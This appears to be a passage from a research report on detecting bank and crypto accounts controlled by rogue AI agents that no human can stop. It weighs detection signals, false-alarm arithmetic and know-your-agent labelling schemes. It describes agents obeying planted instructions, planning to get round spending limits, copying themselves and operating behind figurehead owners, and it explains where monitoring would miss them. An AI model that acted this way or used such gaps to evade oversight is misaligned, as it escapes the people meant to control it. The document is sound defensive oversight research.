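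Some groups of people may be more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that what looked like a bot was a person abroad who spoke little English and wanted to earn money. A bank could make the same mistake with foreign customers, or with disabled customers who use software to fill in forms, though nobody seems to have tested either group. Lawful agents that pay through a direct software connection produce no typing or mouse movement to examine.

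All of these signals weaken when the AI system a bank is looking for adapts to them. Wang and colleagues expect theirs to weaken as agents behave more like people.

### Identity evidence and sources of income

The documents that a bank or its contractor checks when someone opens an account show that a person exists, but not that the person will still control the account a month later. At Running Unattended, for example, a human set up the accounts, gave the AI a prepaid card and stepped back.

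Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, signed a three-year lease and told an agent called Luna to create a shop for under $100,000 using the company's credit card, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, lists the bank account among Luna's tools. Andon Labs is clearly the principal here, but the identity documents on file would be the same if it lost control of Luna.

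Company documents could become harder to interpret. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports that Delaware's Secretary of State has proposed a type of company that an AI agent would run day to day, with a single human or corporate member. The proposal was still a plan in November, when *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026) described it. It would confine these companies to a supervised trial, and their documents would at least disclose the AI. But if the member were another company, a bank would have to search further to find a person.

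Many lawful customers, including recent immigrants and owners of new companies, have little evidence of their identity. Biometric Update reports that the industry is moving towards checks throughout a customer's relationship with a firm. These checks would show more often that a person was present, but not that the person was making the decisions.

Income is another possible signal. The receiving bank sees who pays an account, how much and how often, but rarely what the payments are for. An AI system's account might receive many small payments for digital work and no wages, but so might the accounts of freelance programmers, app developers and automated shops. Running Unattended takes payments through the processor Stripe, so its bank may see only Stripe's transfers, not the individual buyers. No one appears to have measured how well income identifies AI-controlled accounts.

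### Living costs and growing balances

An AI system doesn't need housing, food or medical care. A bank could therefore use the shop names and categories attached to card payments to look for accounts with regular income and no sign of human living costs. No published work has tested this idea. It could only work for personal accounts, because owners aren't supposed to pay their living costs from business accounts. Many people also keep a second account for savings or bills, and the bank that holds it can't see what they spend from accounts at other banks. Payments for computing power may be a more useful signal, though many ordinary firms make them too.

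Banks could also look for a balance that grows steadily while nobody takes money out. They hold the data they need, but would have to wait for months of history. Savers, holding companies and young firms that reinvest their profits would all match the pattern. The signal could also miss the most dangerous accounts, because an agent that spends its surplus on copies of itself, as Qu and colleagues describe, might have a balance that hardly grows. This signal has not been tested on AI-controlled accounts either, but these problems suggest it would be a poor one.

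### Links among accounts

Accounts can be linked by a shared owner, phone number, device or trading partner, or by moving money at the same moments. A bank can see these links among its own accounts, and anyone can look for them on public blockchains. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino note that an agent's operators can copy it perfectly and start new copies at once. The copies might behave so similarly that their accounts stand out as a group, but this is an inference.

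Company groups, families and accountants with many clients also create links between accounts, and unrelated people who use the same AI product may too. Three of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested had identical browser details on Apple computers, so a bank relying on those details could mistake thousands of separate customers for a single network.

The available measurements concern crimes by people. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in which no single payment seems odd, such as mule accounts passing on stolen money. It combines the order and pace of payments with links among accounts. On artificial data covering 3,470 accounts over 90 days, its average F1 was 0.30 for transactions and 0.53 for sessions, modestly better than the 0.23 and 0.50 for simple rules. Even a perfect version would show only that the accounts had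 a common controller, which could be a person, a company or an AI.

### Asking for a person

A bank can contact the customer and see whether someone who understands the account replies. The evidence would be in staff notes of calls and letters. This signal bears more directly than any other on whether a principal exists, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI-run businesses. Silence is weak evidence that no principal exists, since lawful customers travel, fall ill, change their phone numbers and ignore calls that might be scams. It is also possible that whoever replies is a figurehead.

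A more demanding request might work better. The bank could ask the owner to pause the agent's payments for a day or lower its spending limit, which an owner in control should be able to do quickly. This comes close to testing whether a responsible person can stop the system. But it would inconvenience lawful firms, and the bank would learn only that the payments had stopped, not who stopped them.

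### Signs that an agent is disobeying its principal

Srivastava and Paul identify five places where someone could observe a problem with an agent's payment: the agent's reasoning, the payment request, the settlement system, the seller and the principal. No single party can observe all five, and a bank doesn't normally see the reasoning.

Their benchmark includes four kinds of misbehaviour by the agent itself, such as obeying instructions planted by an outsider or planning to get round a spending limit. Detectors that read the agent's reasoning flagged between 35% and 72% of these sessions. Detectors that read only the payment requests flagged between 0% and 13%, which is little use when 6.5% of honest sessions were also flagged.

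Banks should do better when they know what the principal has allowed. In the same benchmark, detectors that read payment requests caught 90% of the sessions in which an agent exceeded its spending limit. Some new accounts would make it easier to compare an agent's payments with its permissions. Ant International, a payments company, introduced a business account in September that agents can use under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026).

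Limits don't stop an agent from misusing money within them. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) recommends combining explicit limits with a risk score based on behaviour. It tests this on simulated agents, including compromised ones, and cautions that the results don't show how the method would perform with real payments.

### One firm, with and without a principal

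Suppose agents do all the daily work of the web-design company that received $9,000 from a client abroad and spent most of it on servers. They find clients, build websites, answer emails and pay bills. In the lawful version, the owner reads a weekly summary and can switch the agents off. In the other version, the owner signed the papers to open the account, but nobody, including the owner, can stop the agents. Nobody has compared a real pair of accounts like this, so everything in the table is inference.

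| Signal | With a principal | Without a principal | Help to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and pace | Payments at all hours, often in bursts | The same | None |
| Device and session data | Mostly automated, with an occasional login by the owner | Automated only | Slight |
| Identity evidence | The owner's genuine passport and company papers | The same | None |
| Sources of income | Fees from real clients | The same | None |
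| Living costs | None, as it is a business account | The same | None |
| Growing balance | The owner takes out $2,000 a month | The money stays in the company or pays for more servers | Slight |
| Links among accounts | Transfers to the owner's personal account | No such transfers, or links to similar companies | Slight |
| Asking for a person | The owner explains the business and can pause the agents | No reply, or a reply from someone who cannot pause them | The most |

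Automated monitoring could easily measure timing and income, but neither distinguishes the two firms. Signs of automation may be most useful for choosing which customers to contact, since asking to speak to a person is too slow and intrusive to do with everyone.

The smaller differences also share an innocent explanation. An owner who trusts the agents might go months without logging in and might leave the profits in the company, so there would be no transfers to a personal account. A scoring system that treated these as three independent warnings would exaggerate the evidence against a firm whose owner had stopped paying attention.

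## How many false alarms to expect

Even a scoring system built from good signals could produce mostly false alarms, because accounts used for rogue AI activity must be very rare, if any exist, while millions of lawful accounts may resemble them.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 10 million agent-run accounts are rogue, and banks screen every account's payments with software that flags 90% of the rogue accounts and 1% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, but a 1% false-positive rate would be a good result, since the payment-request detectors in Srivastava and Paul's benchmark flagged 6.5% of honest sessions.

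Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged account is rogue:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate)

Before a flag, the odds that an account is rogue are 100 to 9,999,900, or about 1 to 100,000. The software flags 90% of rogue accounts and 1% of lawful ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 1,111. In total, it flags 90 rogue accounts and about 100,000 lawful ones, so its precision is 0.09%.

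Better sensitivity would hardly raise precision, which would be only 0.1% even if the software caught all 100 rogue accounts. For software that catches 90 of them to reach 10% precision, it could wrongly flag no more than 810 accounts, a false-positive rate of about 0.008%, or one lawful account in 12,000. Nobody has tested any of the detectors described so far on enough accounts to show that it can achieve this rate.

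### Adding another check

Banks could run a further check on the flagged accounts, such as whether a person ever logs in. Suppose this login check has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that its errors are independent of the payment software's. It would still flag 72 of the 90 rogue accounts and about 1,000 of the 100,000 lawful ones. Precision would rise to 6.7%, but the software and the login check together would miss 28 rogue accounts.

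Independence here means that the lawful accounts wrongly flagged for their payments are no more likely than other lawful accounts to fail the login check. That seems unlikely, because an owner's inattention could cause both warnings. If the login check wrongly flagged 30% of these accounts instead of 1%, 30,000 false flags would remain and precision would be 0.24%. Checks that use unrelated evidence, such as a phone call to the owner, should leave fewer false flags, but staff would have to make the calls.

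Combining many weak signals has a similar problem. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a system that monitors 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15. Each attribute matches 0.5% of innocent people by chance, so an innocent person matches five on average. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁴. But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and there are so many possible combinations that it flags about 226 innocent people in every million. Among 10 million accounts, that would be about 2,260 false flags. With 90 true flags, precision would be under 4%.

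This calculation also assumes that the attributes are independent. Pollanen shows that correlation leaves the average number of matches unchanged but makes very high totals more common, which produces more false alerts. False alerts can also fall more heavily on some groups. In another of his examples, the residents of one neighbourhood are four times as likely as those of another to match each attribute, and they receive about 23 times as many false alerts. A bank's monitoring could likewise flag small firms that automate heavily far more often than other customers.

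### Setting registered agents aside

A bank could avoid most false alarms by not screening agents it already knows are lawful. Suppose principals register 99.9% of lawful agents under a scheme that lets banks recognise them when they pay. That leaves 10,000 unregistered lawful accounts and the 100 rogue ones to screen. The payment software alone would then flag 90 rogue accounts and 100 lawful ones, a precision of about 47%. Cutting the software's false-positive rate a thousandfold without registration would give the same precision.

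This only works if banks can recognise an unregistered agent. Suppose their method also picks up 1 million accounts run by people. The payment software would wrongly flag 1% of those too, making about 10,100 false flags in all, and precision would fall to 0.9%. A million is a reasonable assumption, because a method that misjudged one in 200 accounts run by people would make that many mistakes if banks held 200 million such accounts.

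The 47% precision also depends on no rogue AI being registered. A figurehead could register a company's agent, and an agent that misuses its principal's account might be registered already. If half of the 100 rogue accounts were registered, the software would flag 45 of the 50 unregistered ones and precision would still be 31%, but nobody would be looking at the 50 registered accounts.

### How many agent-run accounts there are

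No one publishes a count of agent-run accounts, so the 10 million is a guess about the fairly near future. The tools that let agents pay are certainly multiplying. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked public servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to other software. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This roughly 34-fold growth is close to the growth in public agent tools of all kinds, which was about 36-fold over the same period. The count includes servers that may have no users, and it leaves out private tools.

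Public blockchains provide more direct figures, at least for x402 payments. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of x402 payments on the Base blockchain. The total rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to over 138 million a little more than a year later, and over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes, and about two-thirds of new wallets now spend within an hour of receiving money. Banks traditionally treat money that leaves soon after it arrives as a sign of laundering, and a rule based on this would flag most new agent wallets.

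Most of these payments may not be commerce. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million in total and made from 491,587 wallets over the 280 days to June 2026. About 21% were fictitious, with a wallet paying itself or money circulating in a closed loop. Another 64% passed between wallets in the same linked group, which could be deliberate inflation or a platform's ordinary bookkeeping. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name, although as much as $20.3 million could be genuine. Because payment facilitators cover the transaction fees, an operator can inflate the count almost for free.

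*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain firm TRM Labs, covers $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. Hodge acknowledges that his tests may be too strict, because they classify a wallet that always pays the same price as a script, and many agents may pay that way. The data vendor Bitquery relies partly on price to tell agents from people, since agents' payments tend to be tiny, but price cannot distinguish an agent from an ordinary script.

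The same problem would raise a bank's false-positive rate. Ling and colleagues explain that the usual signs of fake trading, such as regular timing, identical amounts and a shared source of funds, fail here because lawful agents show them too. They put the most trust in checking whether money reaches anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. Hodge adds that agent payments fall below nearly every limit on value but exceed nearly every limit on number, so controls designed for people would tend to either miss them or flag them all.

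These figures suggest there are fewer than 10 million agent-run accounts today, though they leave out agents that pay by card or from a bank account. A smaller population doesn't necessarily make the search easier. With 500,000 accounts and 100 rogue ones, the payment software's precision would be 1.8%. But if the share of rogue accounts stayed at one in 100,000, only five accounts would be rogue and precision would still be 0.09%.

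### The reports that investigators already receive

If US banks reported all 100,000 falsely flagged accounts, they would add about 2% to the 4.8 million SARs that FinCEN counted in fiscal 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year, up 8% on 2024. Butler (2026) explains in *More SARs, not better ones* that the usual published totals leave out follow-up reports and corrections, which add about 20%. This omission probably explains most of the gap.

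The UK received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, 0.6% fewer than the year before, according to *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), an IPA newsletter for insolvency practitioners. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* shows that banks sent 725,382 of them through the new online portal alone.

Analysts dismiss most alerts before anyone files a report. The best-known figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks. The surveyed banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. EY (2018) surveyed banks in Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere, and found that the share of alerts leading to a report had not improved since 2014. At one report per 25 alerts, the 100,000 flags in the worked example would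 lead to about 4,000 reports. Even if analysts never dismissed a rogue account by mistake, only about 2% of those reports would concern rogue accounts.

Many reports then go unused, at least at first. Among the surveyed banks that kept records, police or other agencies followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. Europol's 2017 study *From Suspicion to Action* estimated that authorities in the EU investigated about 10% of reports further. Both figures are old, and neither fully measures usefulness, since an investigator may find a report in a database years later without telling the bank.

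Newer figures look better because they are shares of investigations or of assets recovered, not shares of reports. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that SARs helped with 36%, by value, of the assets that authorities took or withheld from suspected criminals in the year ending 2023. In the United States, FinCEN says that 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime have links to SARs or large-cash reports. But it lists only about 20,000 SARs as naming FBI subjects, across five programmes, or 0.4% of the year's total. That count leaves out other agencies and older reports, so the true share in use must be higher. FinCEN also advertises that its data are over 90% effective, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that this is the share of surveyed users who said they valued the data.

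Reports can therefore be very useful to an investigator who already has a suspect, even though most lead to nothing when they arrive. An early-warning system needs someone to act on a report at that point, which is likely to get harder as more reports compete for attention. Butler expects filings to increase sharply over the next two to four years as AI systems investigate alerts and draft reports. Banks have little reason to hold back, since regulators punish missed or late reports but not unnecessary ones. Filing is also very uneven. The largest banks file more than 500 SARs a day, while the average community bank files fewer than one a week. A figurehead company at a small bank might be among the few accounts the bank reported that month, which could help or hurt the company's chances of being noticed.

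### Testing a detector without known cases

The 90% sensitivity in the worked example is an assumption. To measure sensitivity, a bank would need to take accounts it knows from another source to be rogue and count how many its software flags. No such accounts have come to light. The bank can't learn much from experience either, because it would never hear about the accounts it missed.

The false-positive rate affects precision far more than sensitivity does, and it is much easier to measure. If rogue accounts are as rare as one in 100,000, nearly every account the software flags is lawful. A bank could run the software on its real customers without acting on the results, and the share flagged would be very close to the false-positive rate.

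When a test makes no mistakes in a trial, the "rule of three" gives a limit on how bad it could still be. If a detector misses a share p of rogue accounts, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A detector that caught all 30 confirmed cases in a test could still miss up to about 10% of future cases, according to the rule of three at 95% confidence. With no confirmed cases, the rule gives no limit on the miss rate. Thirty accounts run by copies of the same AI system would be much weaker evidence than 30 independent cases.

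The rule also applies to false alarms, and it gives the 2.4% limit for Prolific's survey checker. To show a false-positive rate below 0.008%, a detector would have to check about 37,000 lawful accounts without a false alarm. Auditing the unflagged accounts by hand is impractical because rogue accounts are so rare. Showing that no more than 10 remained among 9.9 million would take about 3 million audits, none of which found a rogue account.

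Researchers could use simulated cases instead. With a bank's permission, they could let agents run test accounts and record which ones the software flagged and how long it took. A detector that missed these accounts would probably miss real ones too. Catching them would be weaker evidence that the detector works, because the test agents behave as their designers expect, and a real rogue AI might not.

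Research on money laundering has the same difficulty. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) tests a method for finding suspicious networks of accounts on artificial data with planted laundering patterns. About 70% of the alerts from the best versions were correct, except on the "existing mules" pattern, which was harder to detect, so results for one pattern don't reliably predict results for another.

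Precision in a simulation also depends on how many cases the researchers plant. By Bayes' rule, a detector that is right in 70% of its alerts when one account in 100 is a planted case would be right in only 0.23% if the true share were one in 100,000. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) warns that a standard accuracy score, the ROC-AUC, can look high while false alarms are unmanageable, even when one transaction in 1,000 is laundering. It recommends measures tied to the staff available, such as the number of alerts per 10,000 transactions and the share of true cases among the highest-scoring ones. Banks could judge a search for rogue AI in the same way, by deciding how many alerts their analysts can investigate and counting the simulated cases among that many of the highest-scoring alerts.

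### Whether so many false alarms could be worth it

Computer-security researchers have argued about this problem since the 1990s. In the classic statement of it, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in 10 records. So only two records in 100,000 are signs of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every one would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

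Axelsson believed that staff would learn to ignore such a system even if they had time to investigate every alarm. He found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships, where operators seemed to stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. If he is right, analysts would learn to ignore a system with a precision of 0.09%. An analyst who cleared 10 flags a day would see a rogue account about once every 111 working days, and might not recognise it.

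The usual reply is that some events are so harmful that looking for them is worthwhile even if almost every alarm is false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* accepts the base-rate argument but points out that a detector is useless if people ignore its signals. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before acting on a signal. Waiting could also help a bank, because further payments might show whether an alarm is false, but it uses up the time that an early warning is supposed to provide.

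Investigating a flag pays for itself when

precision × loss prevented > cost of investigating the flag

The loss prevented must therefore exceed the cost per true case, which is the cost of a flag divided by the precision. Two surveys give rough figures for the cost of a flag. The banks in the 2018 survey spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, or $150 per alert. That overstates the cost of a quick review, because the money also paid for many other duties. A full investigation costs much more. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) surveyed 15 large banks and estimated that each SAR they filed took 21.41 hours, against 1.98 hours in FinCEN's own estimate, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The institute's members want lighter reporting duties, so its estimate is probably high. At an assumed $100 an hour, 21.41 hours would cost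 $2,141.

| Search in the worked example | True flags | False flags | Precision | Cost per true case at $150 a flag | Cost per true case at $2,141 a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment software alone | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | $167,000 | $2.4 million |
| With an independent login check | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% | $2,200 | $32,000 |
| With a login check that shares its errors | 72 | 30,000 | 0.24% | $63,000 | $890,000 |
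| Payment software, registered agents set aside | 90 | 100 | 47% | $320 | $4,500 |
| The same, with 1 million human accounts included by mistake | 90 | 10,100 | 0.9% | $17,000 | $240,000 |

Even $2.4 million would be cheap for stopping an AI system that was about to copy itself faster than people could remove the copies, so low precision alone is not a decisive objection. But the table assumes that every true flag leads someone to stop the AI in time. If only one in 10 did, the $2.4 million would become $24 million. If the 10 million accounts also included only one rogue account instead of 100, it would be about $2.4 billion. If there were none, each round of screening with the payment software alone would cost between $15 million and $214 million and find nothing. These figures exclude the harm to lawful customers whose accounts a bank restricts or closes.

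The case for tolerating false alarms therefore depends on how likely a very large loss is, which can't be determined from banking data. The case is much weaker for small accounts. An agent that spends $10 a day would have to run for about 45 years to spend $167,000, so a search that costs this much per true case makes sense only for accounts that could fund serious damage. Limiting the search to accounts that spend heavily on computing power would also reduce the number of lawful accounts flagged by mistake.

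## Identifying lawful agents when they pay

Searching only accounts with heavy spending would avoid some false alarms, but labels that let banks recognise lawful agents could avoid far more. Payment companies are now building them. The idea came from researchers who wanted to track AI agents in general and saw payments as one point where an agent must deal with an outside firm.

### Where the idea came from

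Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, argued that governments need to know who uses agents, where and for what. They assessed three measures:

- **Agent identifiers** are labels on some of an agent's outputs, such as a request to a bank. They show that an agent is involved, and may show which one and who is responsible for it.
- **Real-time monitoring** means that the company running the agent, or a service the agent uses, checks its activity as it happens and can step in.
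- **Activity logs** are records of what went into and came out of the agent, for use after an incident.

The bank, the other party to a payment, or both could see the agent's identifier. If people reported a scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the payments to a file about the agent, then ask the company running it to investigate or shut it down. Monitoring could also flag large transactions or heavy use of computing power, and pause the agent until its user confirmed them. This is close to an early-warning system for rogue AI, although the company running the agent would do much of the monitoring. An agent that someone downloads and runs independently has no such company, and Chan and colleagues accept that a malicious user could avoid oversight this way.

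A year later, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) described systems that could support these labels. One is identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is and linking them to an agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the name privately and release it for legal action. Another is an agent channel, a separate entrance for agents to a service such as a payment system. In an emergency, the service could close this entrance without affecting its human customers. They warned that there might be little time to set up such channels. Developers had a reason to use them while agents struggled with websites designed for people, but that reason weakens as agents improve.

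In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) makes the legal case for labels. Employers and clients have long had to supervise people who act for them, but Kolt argues that their usual methods may fail with AI agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. He therefore recommends new technical and legal infrastructure, and discusses identifiers as one part of it.

### Know your agent

The payments industry calls its version of these checks "know your agent" (KYA). In *KYA*, Quadri (2026) credits the phrase to a 2025 paper by Chaffer on identity for cryptocurrency agents. Davidovic and Tourpe place KYA in the authorisation layer of their model, between the agent's decision and the payment's settlement.

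The proposed design separates the AI agent from the payment system because an AI model may answer the same request differently each time, while a payment system has to apply the same rules every time and often can't reverse a mistake. The agent only proposes a payment. Software with fixed rules then checks the agent's identity, its user's permission and any spending limits, alongside the usual sanctions and money-laundering controls. If the proposal fails these checks, the software rejects it or returns it to the agent. If it passes, the settlement system carries it out without further review, so authorisation is the last good opportunity to stop a payment.

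What should a firm know about an agent? Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, divides KYA into five checks:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? |
| Capability | What can the agent do, and with which model and tools? |
| Authority | What may the agent do, and within what limits? |
| Provenance | Which instruction, data and software led to this payment? |
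| Recourse | Who can pause the agent, withdraw its permission or dispute its actions? |

Gong stresses that being able to make a payment is different from having permission to make it. He also wants firms to keep checking agents after approving them, because an agent's model or tools may change.

Recourse matters most for detecting rogue AI activity. It is hard to verify from documents alone, so a firm would have to test it by asking the named person to pause the agent.

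### One purchase, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard, shows how some of these checks work in practice. It records permission in signed digital documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Either kind can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular purchase.

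Suppose the owner of the web-design company wants an agent to rent servers overnight for up to $300. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates containing the limits. The owner reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by fixed-rule software and not by an AI model. The mandates name the agent's own cryptographic key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
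2. The agent chooses a hosting company, which sends back a signed order listing the servers and a price of $280.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates with its key. A hash, a short code computed from the order, ties both of them to it. If anyone changed the order, the code would no longer match.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the owner's payment details, and sometimes to the card network. They check the signatures and limits, and the agent receives a credential for the payment.
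5. The agent sends this credential and the Checkout Mandates to the hosting company, which checks them against its own order and the owner's limits. Its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this order and takes the money. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

If the owner were at the screen, they would approve the final order and the agent wouldn't need to sign for them.

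The hosting company sees the order and the limits that apply to it. The credential provider and the card network see the payment, but they can't tell from the hash what the owner bought. According to AP2's general description, the network and the card-issuing bank can also learn from the Payment Mandate that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. A bank can't reliably get either fact from an ordinary card payment.

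An investigator could later recover much more. The card network, credential provider or payment processor may be able to supply the Payment Mandate, and the hosting company may be able to supply the Checkout Mandate. The investigator could recompute the hash to confirm that the two belong together, then compare what the owner allowed with what the agent bought. If the shop also used UCP, Google's standard for shopping by agents, the signature of the buyer's platform would also cover the shop's signature, so neither the platform nor the shop could change the order unnoticed.

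This depends on everyone keeping their records, and AP2 leaves the retention period for others to set. It also has no automatic way to fetch a Checkout Mandate, though the specification recommends one. The mandates don't record why the agent wanted the servers or what it did with them. If the agent passed the job to a second agent, the current specification wouldn't cover that step. *AI Identity* (2026), an April review of the field, found that no technical standard covers the whole life of a delegated task.

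AP2 therefore helps more with tracing payments afterward than with flagging them as they happen. When a payment is made, the bank learns little more than that an agent is paying, and the detailed evidence is split among several firms.

### Voluntary, required and compulsory labels

Most current schemes are voluntary. Developers join because shops and banks may be more willing to deal with an agent they can identify. Visa and Mastercard use registration, digital signatures and substitute card numbers to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots, according to Davidovic and Tourpe. In September 2026, the two companies were working on a shared KYA framework with Ant International (IT Finanzmagazin, *Know Your Agent*, 2026). By November, Visa, the business-payment firms BILL and Billtrust, and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys were piloting KYA controls (Daly, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment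 Fraud*, 2026).

Voluntary labels can attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Gong cites two studies of ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, which found many placeholder entries and little activity. Low take-up would make labels much less useful for screening. If only half of the 10 million agents in the earlier example had labels, the payment software's precision would still be about 0.2%.

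Shops and payment firms could require agents to carry labels to gain access. AP2 already does this for its own transactions, since a merchant must receive a suitable Checkout Mandate before completing the order. The rule is easy to impose on a service that deals only with agents, but a website that also serves people must first recognise which visitors are agents. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, that this may be impossible because an agent working in a customer's own browser can look just like the customer. He recommends checking labels where they exist and limiting risky actions whoever takes them, for example with spending caps and a fresh request for the customer's approval.

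A government could go further and require registration by law. Kolt points to a proposal for agent identifiers comparable to business registrations. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest that regulators consider mandatory, verifiable identities for financial bots, linked to legal entities. Such a law would give US banks grounds to report unregistered agents, because running one would be a violation. UK banks would have those grounds only if the law made running one a crime.

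The hard part would be defining an agent. Scripts and payroll programs also make payments, and an agent can write an ordinary program to act for it. Chan and colleagues think extending identifiers to all software could be infeasible. Registers are also politically fragile. The US, for example, rolled back its register of company owners.

Requiring labels for access looks like the most practical of these options for card payments, because card networks already approve each payment and can set conditions without waiting for a new law. They don't control payments between self-custodied wallets.

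### Agents without labels

A labelling scheme might identify only lawful agents, because an AI system that nobody controls has no obvious reason to label itself. Supporters can reply that this is the scheme's purpose, since each lawful agent a bank recognises is one fewer to examine.

The earlier arithmetic supports this reply only if the rogue accounts stay in the unlabelled pool. This is plausible for a criminal earner and for a self-custodied wallet, which may need no label because a blockchain accepts any payment signed with the right key.

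Figurehead companies and misused accounts could well have genuine labels. Banks should therefore keep examining labelled agents, but use the label to choose a different check, such as comparing an agent's payments with its stated purpose. These checks would take up some of the staff time that labels save.

Mandates separately protect against overspending, though not against misuse within their limits. If an agent tries to spend $500 under a $300 mandate, the credential provider should refuse the payment without needing a statistical detector.

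Even if every rogue AI avoided labels, card networks could still use them to count the payments marked as coming from agents. The networks could publish the totals without names, in line with Chan and colleagues' suggestion to publish summary statistics based on identifiers. This would give future estimates of false alarms a much firmer basis.

### The person behind the label

A scheme can verify an agent and its mandate without establishing who gave the mandate. AP2's specification specifies no identity check on the user, and it lets firms rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues more broadly that systems based on cryptographic keys guarantee neither the operator's physical identity nor that the agent is running the expected code.

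An investigator can trace a card payment to a named customer because the bank that issued the card has already identified the cardholder, whereas a stablecoin wallet may not be linked to a name.

*Binding Agent ID* proposes to close the gap with a biometric check on the operator, an identity record on a blockchain and a cryptographic proof of which program ran, and it presents a working prototype. The design should make it harder for a thief to operate someone else's agent, or for anyone to replace the agent's code unnoticed. It wouldn't expose a willing figurehead, who would pass the biometric check using their real identity.

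Mandates that expire quickly might reveal slightly more. If an agent keeps buying servers for six months under mandates that last a day, someone with access to the owner's credential must keep approving new mandates. Those approvals would be better evidence that a human is involved than a passport copied when the account opened, although they wouldn't show whether that person understood the requests or felt able to refuse. A KYA record could also make it quicker to contact someone and ask them to pause the agent.

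Even a correct name may not settle who is liable. Kolt warns that if existing agency law is applied too simply, someone who gave an AI system more freedom might bear less responsibility for it, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. *AI Identity* found that no jurisdiction had set up a liability framework for autonomous agents. Labels would be more useful if the law also required the named person to keep the agent under control.

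### Privacy costs

If agents do much of what people now do for themselves, records about agents will also reveal what people do. Chan and colleagues warn that governments, or the companies that run agents, could use these records for excessive surveillance. An ordinary card statement shows that the owner paid a hosting company $280. The mandates could also show what the owner asked for, what limits they set and whether they were present.

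AP2 reduces this exposure by making the agent disclose only the limits that each firm needs to check. The hash also hides the order from the card network. These protections help customers but leave banks with less information to screen. A bank that received the full order could tell a large purchase of computing power from other technology spending, but it would also see the order details of every lawful customer.

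Identifying agents also creates security risks. Chan and colleagues note that attackers could steal the identifiers, or use leaked records to find valuable agents and learn which services they use. They add that reduced anonymity can discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that identity binding won't suit every use of agents.

A sensible compromise is to collect names only for agents that spend above a threshold. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission already requires identifying information from traders above a certain trading level so that it can combine their accounts. For smaller agents, authorities could receive only totals and request a name when they have a specific reason. This would protect most users' privacy without weakening an early-warning system much, because an agent capable of serious damage would probably need to spend far more than a typical shopping assistant. The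 threshold would have to apply to the combined spending of all of an operator's agents, since many small agents together can spend as much as a large one.

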